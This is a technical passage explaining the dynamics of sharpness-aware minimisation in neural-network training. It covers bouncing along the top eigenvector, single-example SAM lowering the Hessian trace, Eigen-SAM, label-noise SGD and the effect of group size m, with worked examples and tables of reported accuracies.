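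### Why the gradient turns towards the steepest direction

The drift lowers the top eigenvalue only if the gradient lines up with the top eigenvector. Ordinary gradient descent with a small learning rate does the opposite, since it removes the steep component of the gradient first. SAM's behaviour is easiest to see on a quadratic loss, which Bartlett, Long and Bousquet (2023), in *The Dynamics of Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, analysed in detail. If g is the gradient, one SAM update multiplies its component along the i-th eigenvector by

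1 − ηλᵢ − ηρλᵢ²/‖g‖

For the earlier loss with curvatures 10 and 1, setting η = ρ = 0.05 gives factors of 0.5 − 0.25/‖g‖ for the steep component and 0.95 − 0.0025/‖g‖ for the shallow one. While ‖g‖ is large, the steep component shrinks faster, as in gradient descent. Once ‖g‖ falls below 0.5, the steep factor is negative, so the weights overshoot the valley floor in that direction at every step. Below about 0.174, the steep factor also exceeds the shallow one in magnitude, and the gradient starts turning towards the steep direction. At ‖g‖ = 1/6, the factors are −1 and 0.935, so the steep component changes sign but keeps its magnitude, while the shallow one shrinks by 6.5% per step and eventually vanishes.

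SAM thus ends up bouncing from one side of the valley to the other along the steepest direction, at a distance from the floor of

ηρλ₁/(2 − ηλ₁)

In the example this is 0.025/1.5 ≈ 0.017. An update from w₁ = 0.0167 confirms it. The uphill step leads to 0.0667, where the gradient is 0.667. Multiplying by the learning rate gives a move of 0.0333, which takes w₁ to −0.0167.

Bartlett and colleagues proved that SAM reaches this bounce from almost every random starting point. They reversed the sign of the weights at every other step, which turns the bounce into a fixed point and makes SAM equivalent to gradient descent on another function. That function has stationary points along every eigenvector, but only those along the top eigenvector are minima, so the rest are unstable. The proof holds only when ηλ₁ is below ½, and in the example it equals ½. The quadratic result of Wen and colleagues covers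 the example because it holds whenever ηλ₁ is below 1.

The bounce comes from SAM's update rule. SAM's stated objective, the worst loss within the radius, is lowest at the bottom of a quadratic valley, but SAM does not stay there.

When the curvature varies along the valley, the bounce and the drift happen together. For an update that starts at the bouncing distance, Bartlett and colleagues found that the drift is ½ηρ²∇λ₁ multiplied by (1 + ηλ₁/(2 − ηλ₁))², plus an error that is small if the third derivatives change slowly. The extra factor is about 1.78 in the example. Each update moves the weights 0.033 across the valley. If the top eigenvalue changes by 1 per unit of distance, the update also moves them 0.00011 along the valley, which is 300 times less.

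### Why SAM need not reach a minimum

The bounce keeps the weights away from the minimum as long as the learning rate and the radius stay fixed. It shrinks with the learning rate, and at η = 0.001 the distance in the example is 0.00025. Si and Yun showed that on a strongly convex loss (one whose curvature has a positive lower limit in every direction), full-batch SAM with a constant radius approaches the minimum, provided longer runs use smaller learning rates. After T steps, the best loss so far is within order 1/T² of the minimum, ignoring logarithmic factors, whereas gradient descent closes the gap exponentially fast.

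On losses with several valleys, a small learning rate may not help. Si and Yun's example is a sine wave whose valleys are 1.2ρ apart. From a point just above a valley floor, an uphill step of length ρ goes over the crest and lands on the far slope, where the gradient moves the weights further uphill. The weights stop 0.2ρ from the floor, because from there the uphill step lands exactly on the floor of the next valley, where the gradient is zero. The true slope where they stop is about 0.17Kρ, where K is the largest curvature of the loss.

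With mini-batches, SAM can leave an excess loss of order ρ² even when the loss is strongly convex. Si and Yun constructed worst-case examples to prove this, so their results do not predict how far a real network stays from a minimum. They do imply that a training loss slightly above SGD's need not mean a faulty implementation. Lowering the learning rate reduces the part of the excess caused by bouncing, but the rest may disappear only with a smaller radius ρ.

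### Alignment in real networks

In practice, SAM tends to lower the top eigenvalue. *On the Implicit Flatness Bias of Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (2026) trained two networks on CIFAR-100 with 18 values of the radius ρ, for many combinations of learning rate and batch size. In nearly all combinations, a larger radius went with a smaller top eigenvalue as long as training stayed stable. This is consistent with the drift along the top eigenvector, but SAM could also lower the top eigenvalue because it cannot stay at steep minima.

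The limit on steepness follows from the bounce. Gradient descent bounces at constant size when λ₁ = 2/η, and its bounces grow if the valley is any steeper. For SAM, the corresponding condition in the quadratic case is

λ₁(1 + ρλ₁/‖g‖) = 2/η

In the worked example, gradient descent is stable up to a curvature of 40, but SAM is stable only up to 10 when the gradient's length is 1/6. SAM's limit falls further as the gradient shrinks. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization and the Edge of Stability* (2023) found that the largest curvature closely tracked SAM's limit in three deep learning tasks. It also found that gradients at the perturbed points tended to line up better with the top eigenvector than gradients at the weights. This supports the drift mechanism only indirectly, because the mechanism needs the gradient at the weights, which sets the uphill step, to line up with that eigenvector.

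Luo, Truong and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit Eigenvalue Regularization Improves Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, directly measured how well SAM's uphill step aligns with the Hessian's top eigenvector. Their score is 1 minus the distance between the step, rescaled to length 1, and the nearer of the unit eigenvectors v₁ and −v₁, so a perfect match scores 1 and a perpendicular step scores −0.41. When they trained a six-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10 with SAM, alignment was poor during training and SAM did not reduce the top eigenvalue efficiently.

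This does not contradict the full-batch theorem, which does not cover mini-batch SAM. Wen and colleagues had already pointed out that alignment need not hold for mini-batches. *One Size Does Not Fit All* offers an explanation. Near a minimiser the full gradient almost vanishes, so the mini-batch gradient is mostly noise and the uphill step follows the direction of that noise. Its conclusion that the step then carries no information about curvature is probably too strong, because gradient noise can line up with the steep directions, as the stability conditions of Zhou and colleagues allow.

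Luo and colleagues' own analysis shows that mini-batch SAM penalises the top eigenvalue less when its uphill step is poorly aligned with the top eigenvector. They derived a continuous-time approximation that allows the radius ρ to be larger than the learning rate. On average, the weights descend the training loss plus two penalties: ρ times the length of the mini-batch gradient, and ½ρ² times the mini-batch curvature along the uphill step. If the step makes an angle θ with the top eigenvector, the top eigenvalue enters that curvature with weight cos²θ, which is only a quarter at 60°, and the remaining weight goes to the other eigenvalues.

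They also tried to test the near-minimum theory with a reversed SAM, which steps a distance ρ downhill instead of uphill. Since the sign of u does not affect uᵀHu, they argued that if the theory held in practice, reversed SAM should do about as well as SAM. With ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, it reached 94.4% test accuracy, compared with 95.5% for SAM and 95.0% for an explicit penalty on the gradient's length. But reversing the step changes where the weights settle. In a full-batch valley, they settle at distance ρ from the floor, so the downhill step lands on the floor. The gradient there is zero, so the drift stops. The full-batch mechanism therefore also predicts that reversed SAM fails to flatten, and the poor accuracy of reversed SAM is not evidence against that mechanism.

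### Correcting the uphill step

Luo and colleagues' correction, Eigen-SAM, tilts the uphill step towards the top eigenvector. Every 100 updates it estimates this vector by power iteration: it multiplies a random vector by the Hessian five times and rescales it to length 1 after each multiplication. Each product costs about as much as one or two gradients, so the whole method costs 2.05 to 2.10 times as much as SGD, compared with 2 times for SAM. The uphill step becomes

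ρ (u + α s v⊥)

where v⊥ is the part of the estimated eigenvector perpendicular to the gradient, s is +1 or −1 so that the tilt goes towards the nearer end of the eigenvector, and α is the strength of the correction.

The experiments used α = 0.2 throughout, which is a mild correction. If the gradient is perpendicular to the top eigenvector, the corrected step is still about 79° from that eigenvector. The table gives test accuracy in per cent. SGD ran for twice as many training steps as the other two methods to equalise computation.

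| Network | Data | SGD | SAM | Eigen-SAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10 | 94.8 | 95.5 | 95.9 |
| ResNet-18 | CIFAR-100 | 74.6 | 77.4 | 78.3 |
| ResNet-50 | CIFAR-10 | 95.0 | 95.6 | 96.2 |
| ResNet-50 | CIFAR-100 | 76.6 | 79.0 | 79.7 |
| WideResNet | CIFAR-10 | 95.7 | 96.5 | 96.8 |
| WideResNet | CIFAR-100 | 79.8 | 82.0 | 82.8 |
| Pretrained vision transformer, fine-tuned | CIFAR-100 | 88.6 | 89.5 | 89.8 |

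Eigen-SAM's gains over SAM are 0.3 to 0.9 points, with reported uncertainties of 0.1 to 0.2 on most entries from three runs each. The gains hardly depend on how often the eigenvector is updated. With ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, updating it every 1,000 steps, or about every five epochs, gave 78.3% accuracy, the same as updating it every 100 steps. Luo and colleagues report no control that adds a random perpendicular vector of the same size, so part of the gain could come from changing the step and not from using the eigenvector. They compared the Hessian's eigenvalues at the end of training only for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100. There, Eigen-SAM had both a lower top eigenvalue and a lower trace than SAM, so the higher accuracy could be related to either.

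## Why SAM on single examples lowers the Hessian trace

Full-batch SAM lowers the top eigenvalue because its uphill step follows the steepest direction of the whole training loss. When each update uses one example for both gradients, the uphill step follows the steepest direction of that example's loss instead. Wen and colleagues proved that such updates lower the Hessian trace of the whole training loss, which is the main theoretical link between SAM and the trace.

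### The theorem

Take M training examples and a network that produces a single number fₖ(w) for example k. Let Lₖ be the loss on that example, and L the average of all M losses. At each step, single-example SAM (1-SAM) draws one k at random and makes the update

w ← w − η ∇Lₖ(w + ρ ∇Lₖ(w) / ‖∇Lₖ(w)‖)

Training then has two phases:

1. The weights fit the data. They follow nearly the same path as gradient descent, and after about ln(1/(ηρ))/η steps they are within a distance of order ηρ of the set of minimisers.
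2. The weights stay that close to the set and drift along it, in the direction that lowers the Hessian trace fastest.

In symbols, let W(0) be the minimiser that gradient descent would have reached with infinitely small steps, and let W move according to

dW/dτ = −½ P ∇Tr H(W)

where Tr H is the Hessian trace and P removes the part of the gradient that points off the set. After τ/(ηρ²) updates, the weights of 1-SAM are within a distance of order √η + ρ of W(τ), ignoring logarithmic factors. This holds from almost every starting point from which gradient descent reaches the set, and it fails with a probability of order ρ.

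The full-batch theorem has the same form, with the largest eigenvalue in place of the trace. The single-example theorem does not require a gap between the two largest eigenvalues. The radius and the learning rate must both be small, but neither has to be much smaller than the other.

### Each example curves in only one direction

Write the loss on one example as ℓ(fₖ(w)), and let ℓ′ and ℓ″ be its first and second derivatives with respect to the output. For the squared loss, ℓ′ is the error fₖ − yₖ, where yₖ is the label, and ℓ″ is 1. The chain rule gives

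∇Lₖ = ℓ′ ∇fₖ

∇²Lₖ = ℓ″ ∇fₖ∇fₖᵀ + ℓ′ ∇²fₖ

At a perfect fit, ℓ′ is zero, so the second part of the Hessian vanishes. This leaves ℓ″∇fₖ∇fₖᵀ, a rank-one matrix whose only non-zero eigenvalue is ℓ″‖∇fₖ‖², with eigenvector ∇fₖ. The loss on this example is therefore flat to second order in every direction perpendicular to ∇fₖ.

The gradient ∇Lₖ is also a multiple of ∇fₖ, since ℓ′ is a scalar. Close to a perfect fit, the uphill step for one example therefore follows that example's only curved direction, up to an error proportional to the distance from the set of minimisers. This alignment is present from the start, whereas full-batch SAM reaches a similar alignment only after oscillating across the valley for a while, and the proof of that takes many pages.

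The rest of the argument reuses the third-derivative term from the full-batch case. If the uphill step follows the unit vector u, this term moves the weights along the set by −½ηρ² times the gradient of uᵀHu. Now H is the Hessian of one example and u its top eigenvector, so an update on example k moves the weights along the set by about

−½ηρ² ∇λ₁(Hₖ)

where λ₁(Hₖ) is the example's only non-zero eigenvalue.

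Since the other eigenvalues are zero, λ₁(Hₖ) is also the trace of Hₖ. Traces add up, so averaging over the examples gives

average of λ₁(Hₖ) = average of Tr Hₖ = Tr H

Over many updates, the effects of the random draws average out and the weights move in a direction that reduces the Hessian trace of the whole loss, although no update computes the trace or any second derivative.

An example with two weights and two training examples illustrates the identity. Suppose the loss is squared and the output gradients are (2, 0) and (0, 1). The training examples' Hessians are then diag(4, 0) and diag(0, 1), and their top eigenvalues, 4 and 1, average 2.5. The Hessian of the whole loss is the average of the two Hessians, diag(2, 0.5). Its trace is also 2.5, but its top eigenvalue is only 2.

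The output gradients need not be perpendicular for the average of the single-example top eigenvalues to equal the trace of the whole Hessian. With output gradients (1, 1) and (1, 0), the single-example Hessians have top eigenvalues 2 and 1, which average 1.5. The whole Hessian has rows (1, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.5), so its trace is also 1.5, while its top eigenvalue is about 1.31.

The rank-one structure also removes the conflict between the three definitions of sharpness. When an example's Hessian has only one non-zero eigenvalue, its largest and smallest non-zero eigenvalues are the same, so the worst direction and the gradient direction give the same curvature. The average direction gives that curvature divided by the number of weights. Wen and colleagues proved that all three penalties, computed on each example and then averaged, favour minimisers with a small trace. In this limit, the Hessian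 term that SAM drops from its gradient would therefore not change which minimisers are favoured, although it changes them completely in the full-batch case.

### The drift in the model with two weights

The earlier model with loss ½(ab − 1)² has one training example, so 1-SAM and full-batch SAM are the same method there. It cannot show the difference between them, but it allows an exact calculation of the drift.

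The point (4, 0.25) is a perfect fit with trace 16.06. A step of length ρ = 0.05 across the valley leads to about (4.0031, 0.2999), where the gradient is (0.0601, 0.8028). Its component across the valley is 0.805, and its component along the curve of perfect fits is 0.0099, about 80 times smaller. A step to the other side leads to (3.9969, 0.2001), where these components are −0.801 and 0.0099. As the weights bounce from side to side, the component across the valley alternates in sign and cancels, but the component along the curve always has the same sign and accumulates.

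Along the curve, each update changes the weights by

- a: −ηρ² · a(a² − b²)/(a² + b²)
- b: +ηρ² · b(a² − b²)/(a² + b²)

Together these changes reduce a² − b², which plain gradient descent keeps constant, by the fraction 2ηρ² per update, so under SAM the difference decays exponentially, shrinking by a factor of e² ≈ 7.4 every 1/(ηρ²) updates. The trace equals √((a² − b²)² + 4). The table shows the run with η = 0.01 and ρ = 0.05.

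| Updates | a | b | Hessian trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 0.25 | 16.06 |
| 20,000 | 2.46 | 0.41 | 6.19 |
| 40,000 | 1.60 | 0.63 | 2.94 |
| 80,000 | 1.08 | 0.93 | 2.02 |

The training loss stays close to zero throughout, while the trace falls almost to its minimum of 2 at (1, 1). The formula is accurate only for small learning rates. With η = 0.1, the product of learning rate and curvature at the starting point is 1.6, close to the value of 2 at which gradient descent becomes unstable. The bounce would then extend about 0.2 to each side, too far for the expansion to be accurate.

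### Two examples with different curvature

The loss with four weights on which the three methods ended at three different minimisers shows how 1-SAM differs from the others. Wen and colleagues treated its two terms as two training examples:

L₁ = F₁x₃², with F₁ = x₁² + 6x₂² + 8

L₂ = F₂x₄², with F₂ = 4(1 − x₁)² + (1 − x₂)² + 1

The loss on example 1 curves only along x₃, and the loss on example 2 only along x₄. When 1-SAM draws example 1, the uphill step takes x₃ to about ±ρ, and the gradient there includes ρ²∇F₁. The update therefore moves (x₁, x₂) by −ηρ²∇F₁. An update on example 2 moves them by −ηρ²∇F₂.

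Each example comes up half the time, so the weights on average descend F₁ + F₂, which is the trace of the whole loss up to a constant factor. They stop where the two pushes cancel:

2x₁ = 8(1 − x₁), so x₁ = 4/5

12x₂ = 2(1 − x₂), so x₂ = 1/7

Single updates still move the weights at this point. Updates on example 1 pull them towards (0, 0) and updates on example 2 pull them equally strongly towards (1, 1), so the weights jitter slightly around (4/5, 1/7).

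Full-batch SAM ends at (0, 0) because F₁ is larger than F₂ everywhere in this region. SAM's uphill step settles along x₃, and F₂ does not affect the drift. Descent on the gradient-direction loss settles along x₄, where the curvature is lower, and ends at (1, 1).

1-SAM ends at a point with a lower Hessian trace but a higher top eigenvalue than the full-batch endpoint. Someone who measured only the top eigenvalue would conclude that 1-SAM had found the sharper minimum. With very small groups of examples, the trace is the quantity to check.

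### How long the drift takes

One unit of τ corresponds to 1/(ηρ²) updates. Halving the radius ρ therefore makes the same drift take four times as many updates, and halving the learning rate η makes it take twice as many. The table converts this scale into epochs for a training set of 50,000 images, the size of CIFAR-10. The last column uses about as many updates per epoch as most runs do, although the theorem covers only batch size one.

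| η | ρ | Updates, 1/(ηρ²) | Epochs at batch size 1 | Epochs at batch size 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 4,000 | 0.08 | 10 |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 100,000 | 2 | 256 |
| 0.01 | 0.05 | 40,000 | 0.8 | 102 |
| 0.001 | 0.005 | 40 million | 800 | 102,000 |

A run of 200 epochs at batch size 128 has about 78,000 updates. At a learning rate of 0.1, this gives about twenty units of drift with SAM's default radius, but less than one with a radius of 0.01. A small radius could thus leave the trace almost unchanged just because training ends too early.

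These numbers are only a rough guide, because the theorem gives the order of magnitude for small η and ρ and leaves out a constant that depends on how steeply the trace changes along the set of minimisers. In the loss with four weights, the distance of x₁ from its endpoint shrinks tenfold in 0.46 units, while a² − b² in the model with two weights takes 1.15 units to shrink tenfold. Real networks could differ far more. The matching formula for the fitting phase gives 53 updates for η = 0.1 and ρ = 0.05, which is fewer than any large image classifier needs to fit its training set.

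The learning rate also falls during most runs. After a tenfold cut, the drift takes ten times as many updates to cover the same distance, so most of it has to happen while the learning rate is still high. This seems to conflict with Zhou and colleagues' success in using SAM only for the last few epochs, although their schedules left out the last learning-rate cut and they did not report the trace.

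The experiment in the last row of the table shows that the scale can be far too long. In *Unveiling m-Sharpness Through the Structure of Stochastic Gradient Noise*, Luo, Harandi and colleagues (2025) started training at a deliberately bad minimum with η = 0.001 and ρ = 0.005, and found that the weights escaped faster when fewer examples shared an uphill step. The scale for these settings is 40 million updates. An ordinary experiment is far shorter, so the drift must have been much faster than the scale suggests. Either the trace changed very steeply near that minimum, or a stronger effect moved the weights. One candidate is SAM's penalty on the length of the sampled gradients, which has strength ρ instead of ρ² and acts wherever the fit is not yet perfect.

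### Where the theorem stops applying

The rank-one argument applies only when the model has one output per example. A ten-class classifier has ten outputs, and with cross-entropy loss the Hessian of one example can have rank nine. The gradient is then a combination of nine directions of curvature, and it need not align with the direction of highest curvature. Even if it did, SAM would lower the Hessian's top eigenvalue rather than its trace, which is larger.

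Cross-entropy causes a second problem because Wen and colleagues assume that each example's loss has its minimum where the output equals the label and curves upwards there. With ordinary labels, cross-entropy keeps falling as the outputs grow and never reaches a minimum at finite weights. Wrong labels, heavy data augmentation or early stopping can also keep a network from a perfect fit. The term ℓ′∇²fₖ then stays in the Hessian, and the rank-one form is only an approximation. The theorem also requires the examples' output gradients to be linearly independent, which is possible only with at least as many weights as examples.

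The theorem requires the radius ρ and the learning rate η to be small enough that (η + ρ) ln(1/(ηρ)) is small. For η = 0.1 and ρ = 0.05 this is 0.79, which is not small. For η = 0.001 and ρ = 0.01 it is 0.13, but the drift then takes on the order of ten million updates. The theorem is therefore most reliable at settings where the drift takes more updates than most people can run.

Momentum, weight decay and normalisation layers are also missing, and Wen and colleagues list all three as open problems. Weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each update, can matter as much as SAM. In the model with two weights, the trace a² + b² is the squared length of the weight vector, so SAM's drift has the same effect along the curve as weight decay with coefficient ρ². This coefficient is 0.0025 for ρ = 0.05 and 0.0001 for ρ = 0.01. Image classifiers often use a weight decay of 0.0005, so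 at the smaller radius most of the fall in the trace would come from weight decay.

Normalisation layers rescale the signals inside the network, so multiplying the weights before them by a constant leaves the outputs unchanged. Doubling these weights divides their part of the trace by four, so the trace may be lower only because the weights are larger.

The base optimiser may matter too. *Adam Reduces a Unique Form of Sharpness* (2025) finds that Adam and SGD penalise different quantities when the training labels are noisy. The paper does not analyse SAM, but this result is a reason not to assume that SAM on top of Adam lowers the trace in the same way.

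The central step of the argument fails for batches of more than one example. Wen and colleagues give a counterexample with two quadratic losses, ½wᵀA₁w and ½wᵀA₂w, which can stand for two batches. The gradient of the first, A₁w, follows the top eigenvector of A₁ only if w does, and the same holds for A₂. With A₁ = diag(2, 1) and A₂ = diag(1, 2), w would have to lie along both axes at once. At least one of the two uphill steps must therefore deviate from the top eigenvector of its matrix, by an amount that depends on w. An analysis of ordinary batch sizes would need the long-run distribution of the gradient's direction, and Wen and colleagues leave this open.

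### A guarantee after a finite number of steps

The theorem follows a path but gives no number of steps after which the weights are flat to a given accuracy. In *How to escape sharp minima with random perturbations*, Ahn, Jadbabaie and Sra prove guarantees of this kind for two related algorithms. They divide the trace by the number of weights d. A point counts as approximately flat to accuracy ε if

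- it lies within ε of a minimiser, and
- at that minimiser, the slope of the divided trace along the set of minimisers is at most √ε.

In the model with two weights and ε = 0.01, the minimisers between (1, 1) and about (1.036, 0.965) pass this test, and the trace there is at most 2.005. In general, a small slope guarantees only that small moves can barely lower the trace, and a much flatter minimiser may exist elsewhere.

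Both algorithms use plain gradient descent until the full gradient is short. From then on they add a correction v to it:

w ← w − η(∇L(w) + v)

In the simpler algorithm, v is the gradient of the whole loss after a step of length ρ in a random direction. In the algorithm inspired by SAM, v is the gradient of the loss on one randomly drawn example after a step of length ρ up or down that example's gradient, chosen by a coin toss. Both algorithms remove the part of v parallel to the full gradient, so the correction does not interfere with fitting the data.

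| Correction | Steps to accuracy ε, up to constants |
|---|---|
| Random direction | 1/ε³ |
| One example's gradient | 1/(dε²) · max(1, 1/(d³ε)) |

Making ε ten times smaller requires 1,000 times as many steps with random directions but only 100 times as many with example gradients. The factor with the maximum can be ignored for any real network, since at ε = 0.01 it matters only for models with four weights or fewer. The constants depend on other properties of the loss, which may grow with the size of the network, so the factor 1/d does not prove that larger networks become flat sooner.

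The earlier example with output gradients (2, 0) and (0, 1) shows where the gain comes from. A random direction measures the average curvature, which is the trace divided by d, or 2.5/2 = 1.25. A single example's gradient direction measures that example's full curvature, which is 4 or 1, and these average to 2.5, the full trace. The difference is much larger with millions of weights, because the loss is nearly flat along almost every random direction.

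Both the uphill step and the gradient at its end have to come from the same single example. If the step uses one example but the gradient at its end comes from the whole loss, the curvatures in the same case are 2 and 0.5, which average only 1.25. In general, this reduces the gain over random directions from a factor of d to d/M, where M is the number of examples. The proof sketch derives these factors by assuming that the output gradients are perpendicular, but the full proof does not need that assumption.

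Unlike SAM, the SAM-inspired algorithm computes the full gradient at every step, which would be far too slow for a large training set. Its analysis also assumes a start close to the set of minimisers. The result supports the mechanism behind 1-SAM but does not establish a rate for 1-SAM.

Ahn and colleagues also tested the algorithms on a ResNet-18 that began at a sharp minimum with 100% training accuracy on CIFAR-10 but only 48% test accuracy. They used a learning rate of 0.001, at which plain SGD stays at that minimum. The algorithms kept training accuracy at 100% while steadily lowering the Hessian trace. Perturbing along example gradients worked better than random perturbation, even with a smaller radius, and a batch size of 1 was quite effective compared with 64 and 128. They noted that a smaller batch seemed to have the same effect as a larger radius, so a comparison at a fixed radius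 may exaggerate the advantage of small batches. The test shows that the method can leave a very bad minimum, but ordinary training rarely ends in one.

### Label noise also lowers the trace

SAM is not the only method that descends the Hessian trace using ordinary gradients. SGD does so as well if the labels receive fresh random noise at every step. Damian, Ma and Lee (2021), in *Label Noise SGD Provably Prefers Flat Global Minimizers*, add either +σ or −σ to each label before they compute the gradient of a squared loss. For small learning rates, training then approximately minimises

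L(w) + (ησ²/B) · ¼ Tr H(w)

where B is the batch size. The penalty grows with the learning rate and the noise, and shrinks as the batch grows.

*What Happens after SGD Reaches Zero Loss?* (Li, Wang and Arora, 2021) explains how noise with an average of zero can produce a steady drift. The noise pushes the weights off the set of minimisers, and the gradient pulls them back. Label noise is strongest in the directions where this pull is strongest, so the weights fluctuate by the same amount in every curved direction. The fluctuations cancel over time, but the third-derivative term depends on their square and does not. Because all curved directions contribute equally, this term adds up to the gradient of the trace. In SAM, the displacement comes from the uphill step instead of noise, and 1-SAM covers the curved directions one example at a time.

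The average movement per update along the set of minimisers is

- 1-SAM: −½ηρ² times the gradient of the trace
- SGD with label noise: −¼η²σ²/B times the gradient of the trace

The drift from label noise and the drift from SAM are equal when ρ = σ√(η/(2B)). With η = 0.1 and σ = 1, this gives a radius of 0.02 for a batch of 128 and 0.22 for a batch of one. Cutting the learning rate tenfold makes the drift from label noise 100 times slower but SAM's drift only ten times slower. SAM therefore keeps more of its flattening effect than label noise does late in a schedule that lowers the learning rate.

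At large learning rates, label noise also penalises high eigenvalues more than the trace does. The exact penalty found by Damian and colleagues is, for each eigenvalue λ,

λ/4 + ηλ²/16 + η²λ³/48 + …

When ηλ is 0.1, the extra terms add under 3% to the first one. When ηλ is 1, they add 39%.

Ordinary mini-batch SGD lacks this drift. At a perfect fit, every example's gradient is zero, so there is no gradient noise and the weights stay where they are, however sharp the minimum. Under SAM the examples' gradients are also zero at a perfect fit, but the uphill step keeps its full length however small the gradient, unless it is exactly zero. Wen and colleagues proved that if the points where an example's gradient is zero have zero volume, then SAM started from a random point almost never reaches an exact zero, except at a countable set of learning rates.

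The theory of label noise is more developed than that of 1-SAM. Damian and colleagues extended their result to classification and to SGD with momentum. *Simplicity Bias via Global Convergence of Sharpness Minimization* (2024) shows that, in the model it studies, SGD with label noise comes within ε of the lowest trace of any perfect fit after about log(1/ε)/η² steps. The 1-SAM theorem includes no such guarantee, and the drift it describes can end at a point where the trace is only locally lowest.

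Some of this work also connects the lower trace to generalisation. Li and colleagues analysed a linear model in which only κ of the d inputs matter and each coefficient is written in terms of products of weights. SGD with label noise needs on the order of κ ln d examples to learn this model, whereas gradient descent from a large initialisation needs on the order of d. Ignoring constant factors, that is about 92 examples compared with 10,000 when κ = 10 and d = 10,000.

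*The Inductive Bias of Flatness Regularization for Deep Matrix Factorization* (2023) reports the same tendency in an experiment. With label noise, the trace and the test loss fell together, while mini-batch SGD without label noise ended with a much larger test loss. In that model, a low trace goes with a low nuclear norm (the sum of a matrix's singular values), which favours simple, low-rank solutions. In both cases the true answer has the kind of simplicity that a low trace favours, but this is not guaranteed for an image classifier.

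## Choosing how many examples share a perturbation

Single-example SAM and full-batch SAM are the two ends of a range. Between them, m examples share one uphill step, and many people set m without noticing, through the batch size and the number of processors. In m-SAM, a batch of B examples splits into B/m groups. Each group G has its own loss L_G and takes its own uphill step, and the update averages the resulting gradients:

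w ← w − η · average over groups of ∇L_G(w + ρ∇L_G(w)/‖∇L_G(w)‖)

Setting m = B gives mini-batch SAM. Each update processes every example twice for any m, so a smaller m adds no arithmetic but can add a lot of running time.

### Smaller groups usually generalise better

Foret and colleagues trained a small ResNet on CIFAR-10 with several values of m and found that smaller values tended to give lower test error. They also defined m-sharpness as the largest rise in loss within the radius, computed separately for each group of m examples and then averaged. On two public collections of trained networks, m-sharpness predicted the generalisation gap better when m was smaller. Sharpness over the whole training set, the quantity in SAM's stated objective, was a poorer predictor.

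In their study of m-sharpness, Luo and colleagues trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 with a batch size of 128. The table gives test accuracy for ordinary SAM and the unnormalised variant.

| Examples per uphill step | SAM | Unnormalised SAM | Seconds per epoch (SAM) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole training set | 78.15% | 78.63% | not reported |
| 128 | 78.90% | 78.94% | 13.6 |
| 64 | 79.35% | 79.16% | 26.4 |
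| 32 | 80.02% | 80.02% | 49.9 |
| 16 | 80.47% | 80.46% | 92.2 |
| 8 | 80.72% | 80.66% | 175.5 |

In the same study, SGD trained for twice as many epochs reached 78.91%. Mini-batch SAM therefore had no advantage over SGD at equal computation in this setting, and the gains appeared only when the groups sharing a perturbation were smaller than the batch.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2022), in *Towards Understanding Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, compared four treatments at batch size 128: no perturbation, a random perturbation, SAM's usual perturbation, and an uphill step computed from a different mini-batch. The last was meant to represent the whole training set, but it is not the same as a full-batch step. They tested several radii with ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and ResNet-34 on CIFAR-100. Only SAM's usual perturbation helped substantially.

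In another of their experiments, m was equal to the batch size. On CIFAR-10, SAM lowered the test error from 6.17% to 5.16% with batches of 128, but only from 7.14% to 6.80% with batches of 1,024. On CIFAR-100, the gain shrank much less, from 1.45 percentage points to 1.22. Changing the batch size also changes the ordinary gradient noise, so the experiments that hold it fixed are better evidence of the effect of m.

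There is at least one exception. When Li, Zhang and Giannakis (2025) trained a Transformer on the translation dataset IWSLT-14 in *VASSO*, its translation score fell as m fell, even after they tuned the radius. Nearly all the positive results come from image classifiers.

### Two explanations that failed

The effect of m may arise because a single gradient step finds the worst displacement more accurately for a small group. Andriushchenko and Flammarion found some support for this. For a normally trained CIFAR-10 network and groups of 1,024, searching with 100 steps found up to ten times as much sharpness as one step, and the gap tended to be smaller for smaller groups. But training with ten uphill steps and m = 256 did not noticeably improve the test error. On CIFAR-10, it only lowered the best radius from 0.1 to 0.05.

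The other candidate was batch normalisation, which uses averages over the examples processed together. Smaller groups make these averages noisier, which is known to improve generalisation. Andriushchenko and Flammarion therefore switched to group normalisation, which treats each example separately. With a batch of 256, reducing m from 256 to 4 still improved test error significantly on both datasets, even with the best radius for each m.

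They proposed instead that a smaller m steers training towards simpler solutions, and proved this for a linear model in which each coefficient is the difference of two squared weights. In that model, gradient descent finds sparser solutions (fewer coefficients that matter) when the starting weights α are smaller. Unnormalised SAM acts like gradient descent with α multiplied by about e^(−ρΔ). With n training examples, Δ is typically n times as large for single-example uphill steps as for full-batch ones. If there are 100 examples and full-batch steps reduce the effective α by 1%, single-example steps reduce it by about 63%.

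Δ grows with the training loss summed over the run, so this bias builds up while the model is still fitting the data. The drift in the single-example SAM theorem, by contrast, happens after the fit is nearly perfect.

### A penalty on gradient noise

Luo and colleagues derived an effect of m that also builds up during fitting, but applies to general smooth losses. The derivation is short for the unnormalised variant, which approximately minimises the loss plus ρ/2 times the squared length of the gradient. In m-SAM this applies to each group's own loss, so averaged over random groups, the update descends

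L + (ρ/2) · average of ‖∇L_G‖²

A group's gradient is the full gradient plus noise, so its squared length is

‖∇L‖² + 2∇L·noise + ‖noise‖²

The noise is zero on average, so the middle term disappears. Let V be the covariance matrix of the noise in one example's gradient. Its trace, tr V, is the average squared length of that noise, and averaging over m independent examples divides it by m. On average, unnormalised m-SAM therefore descends

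L + (ρ/2)‖∇L‖² + (ρ/2m) tr V

Suppose ‖∇L‖² = 0.1, tr V = 200 and ρ = 0.1. The penalty on the full gradient is 0.005 for every m. The noise penalty is 0.1 × 200/256 ≈ 0.078 for m = 128 and 0.1 × 200/32 = 0.625 for m = 16, eight times as much. The noise penalty is zero if the uphill step uses the full batch. Li and colleagues measured a signal-to-noise ratio of only 0.01 to 0.1 while training ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, which suggests that the noise penalty is usually larger than the penalty on the full gradient.

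Reducing the batch size to 16 would produce the same average motion as splitting a batch of 128 into groups of 16, but with larger random fluctuations around it. Splitting the batch averages eight group gradients at each update, which cuts the variance of the fluctuations to an eighth. Luo and colleagues regard this as a further advantage of m-SAM, because large fluctuations can counteract the penalty.

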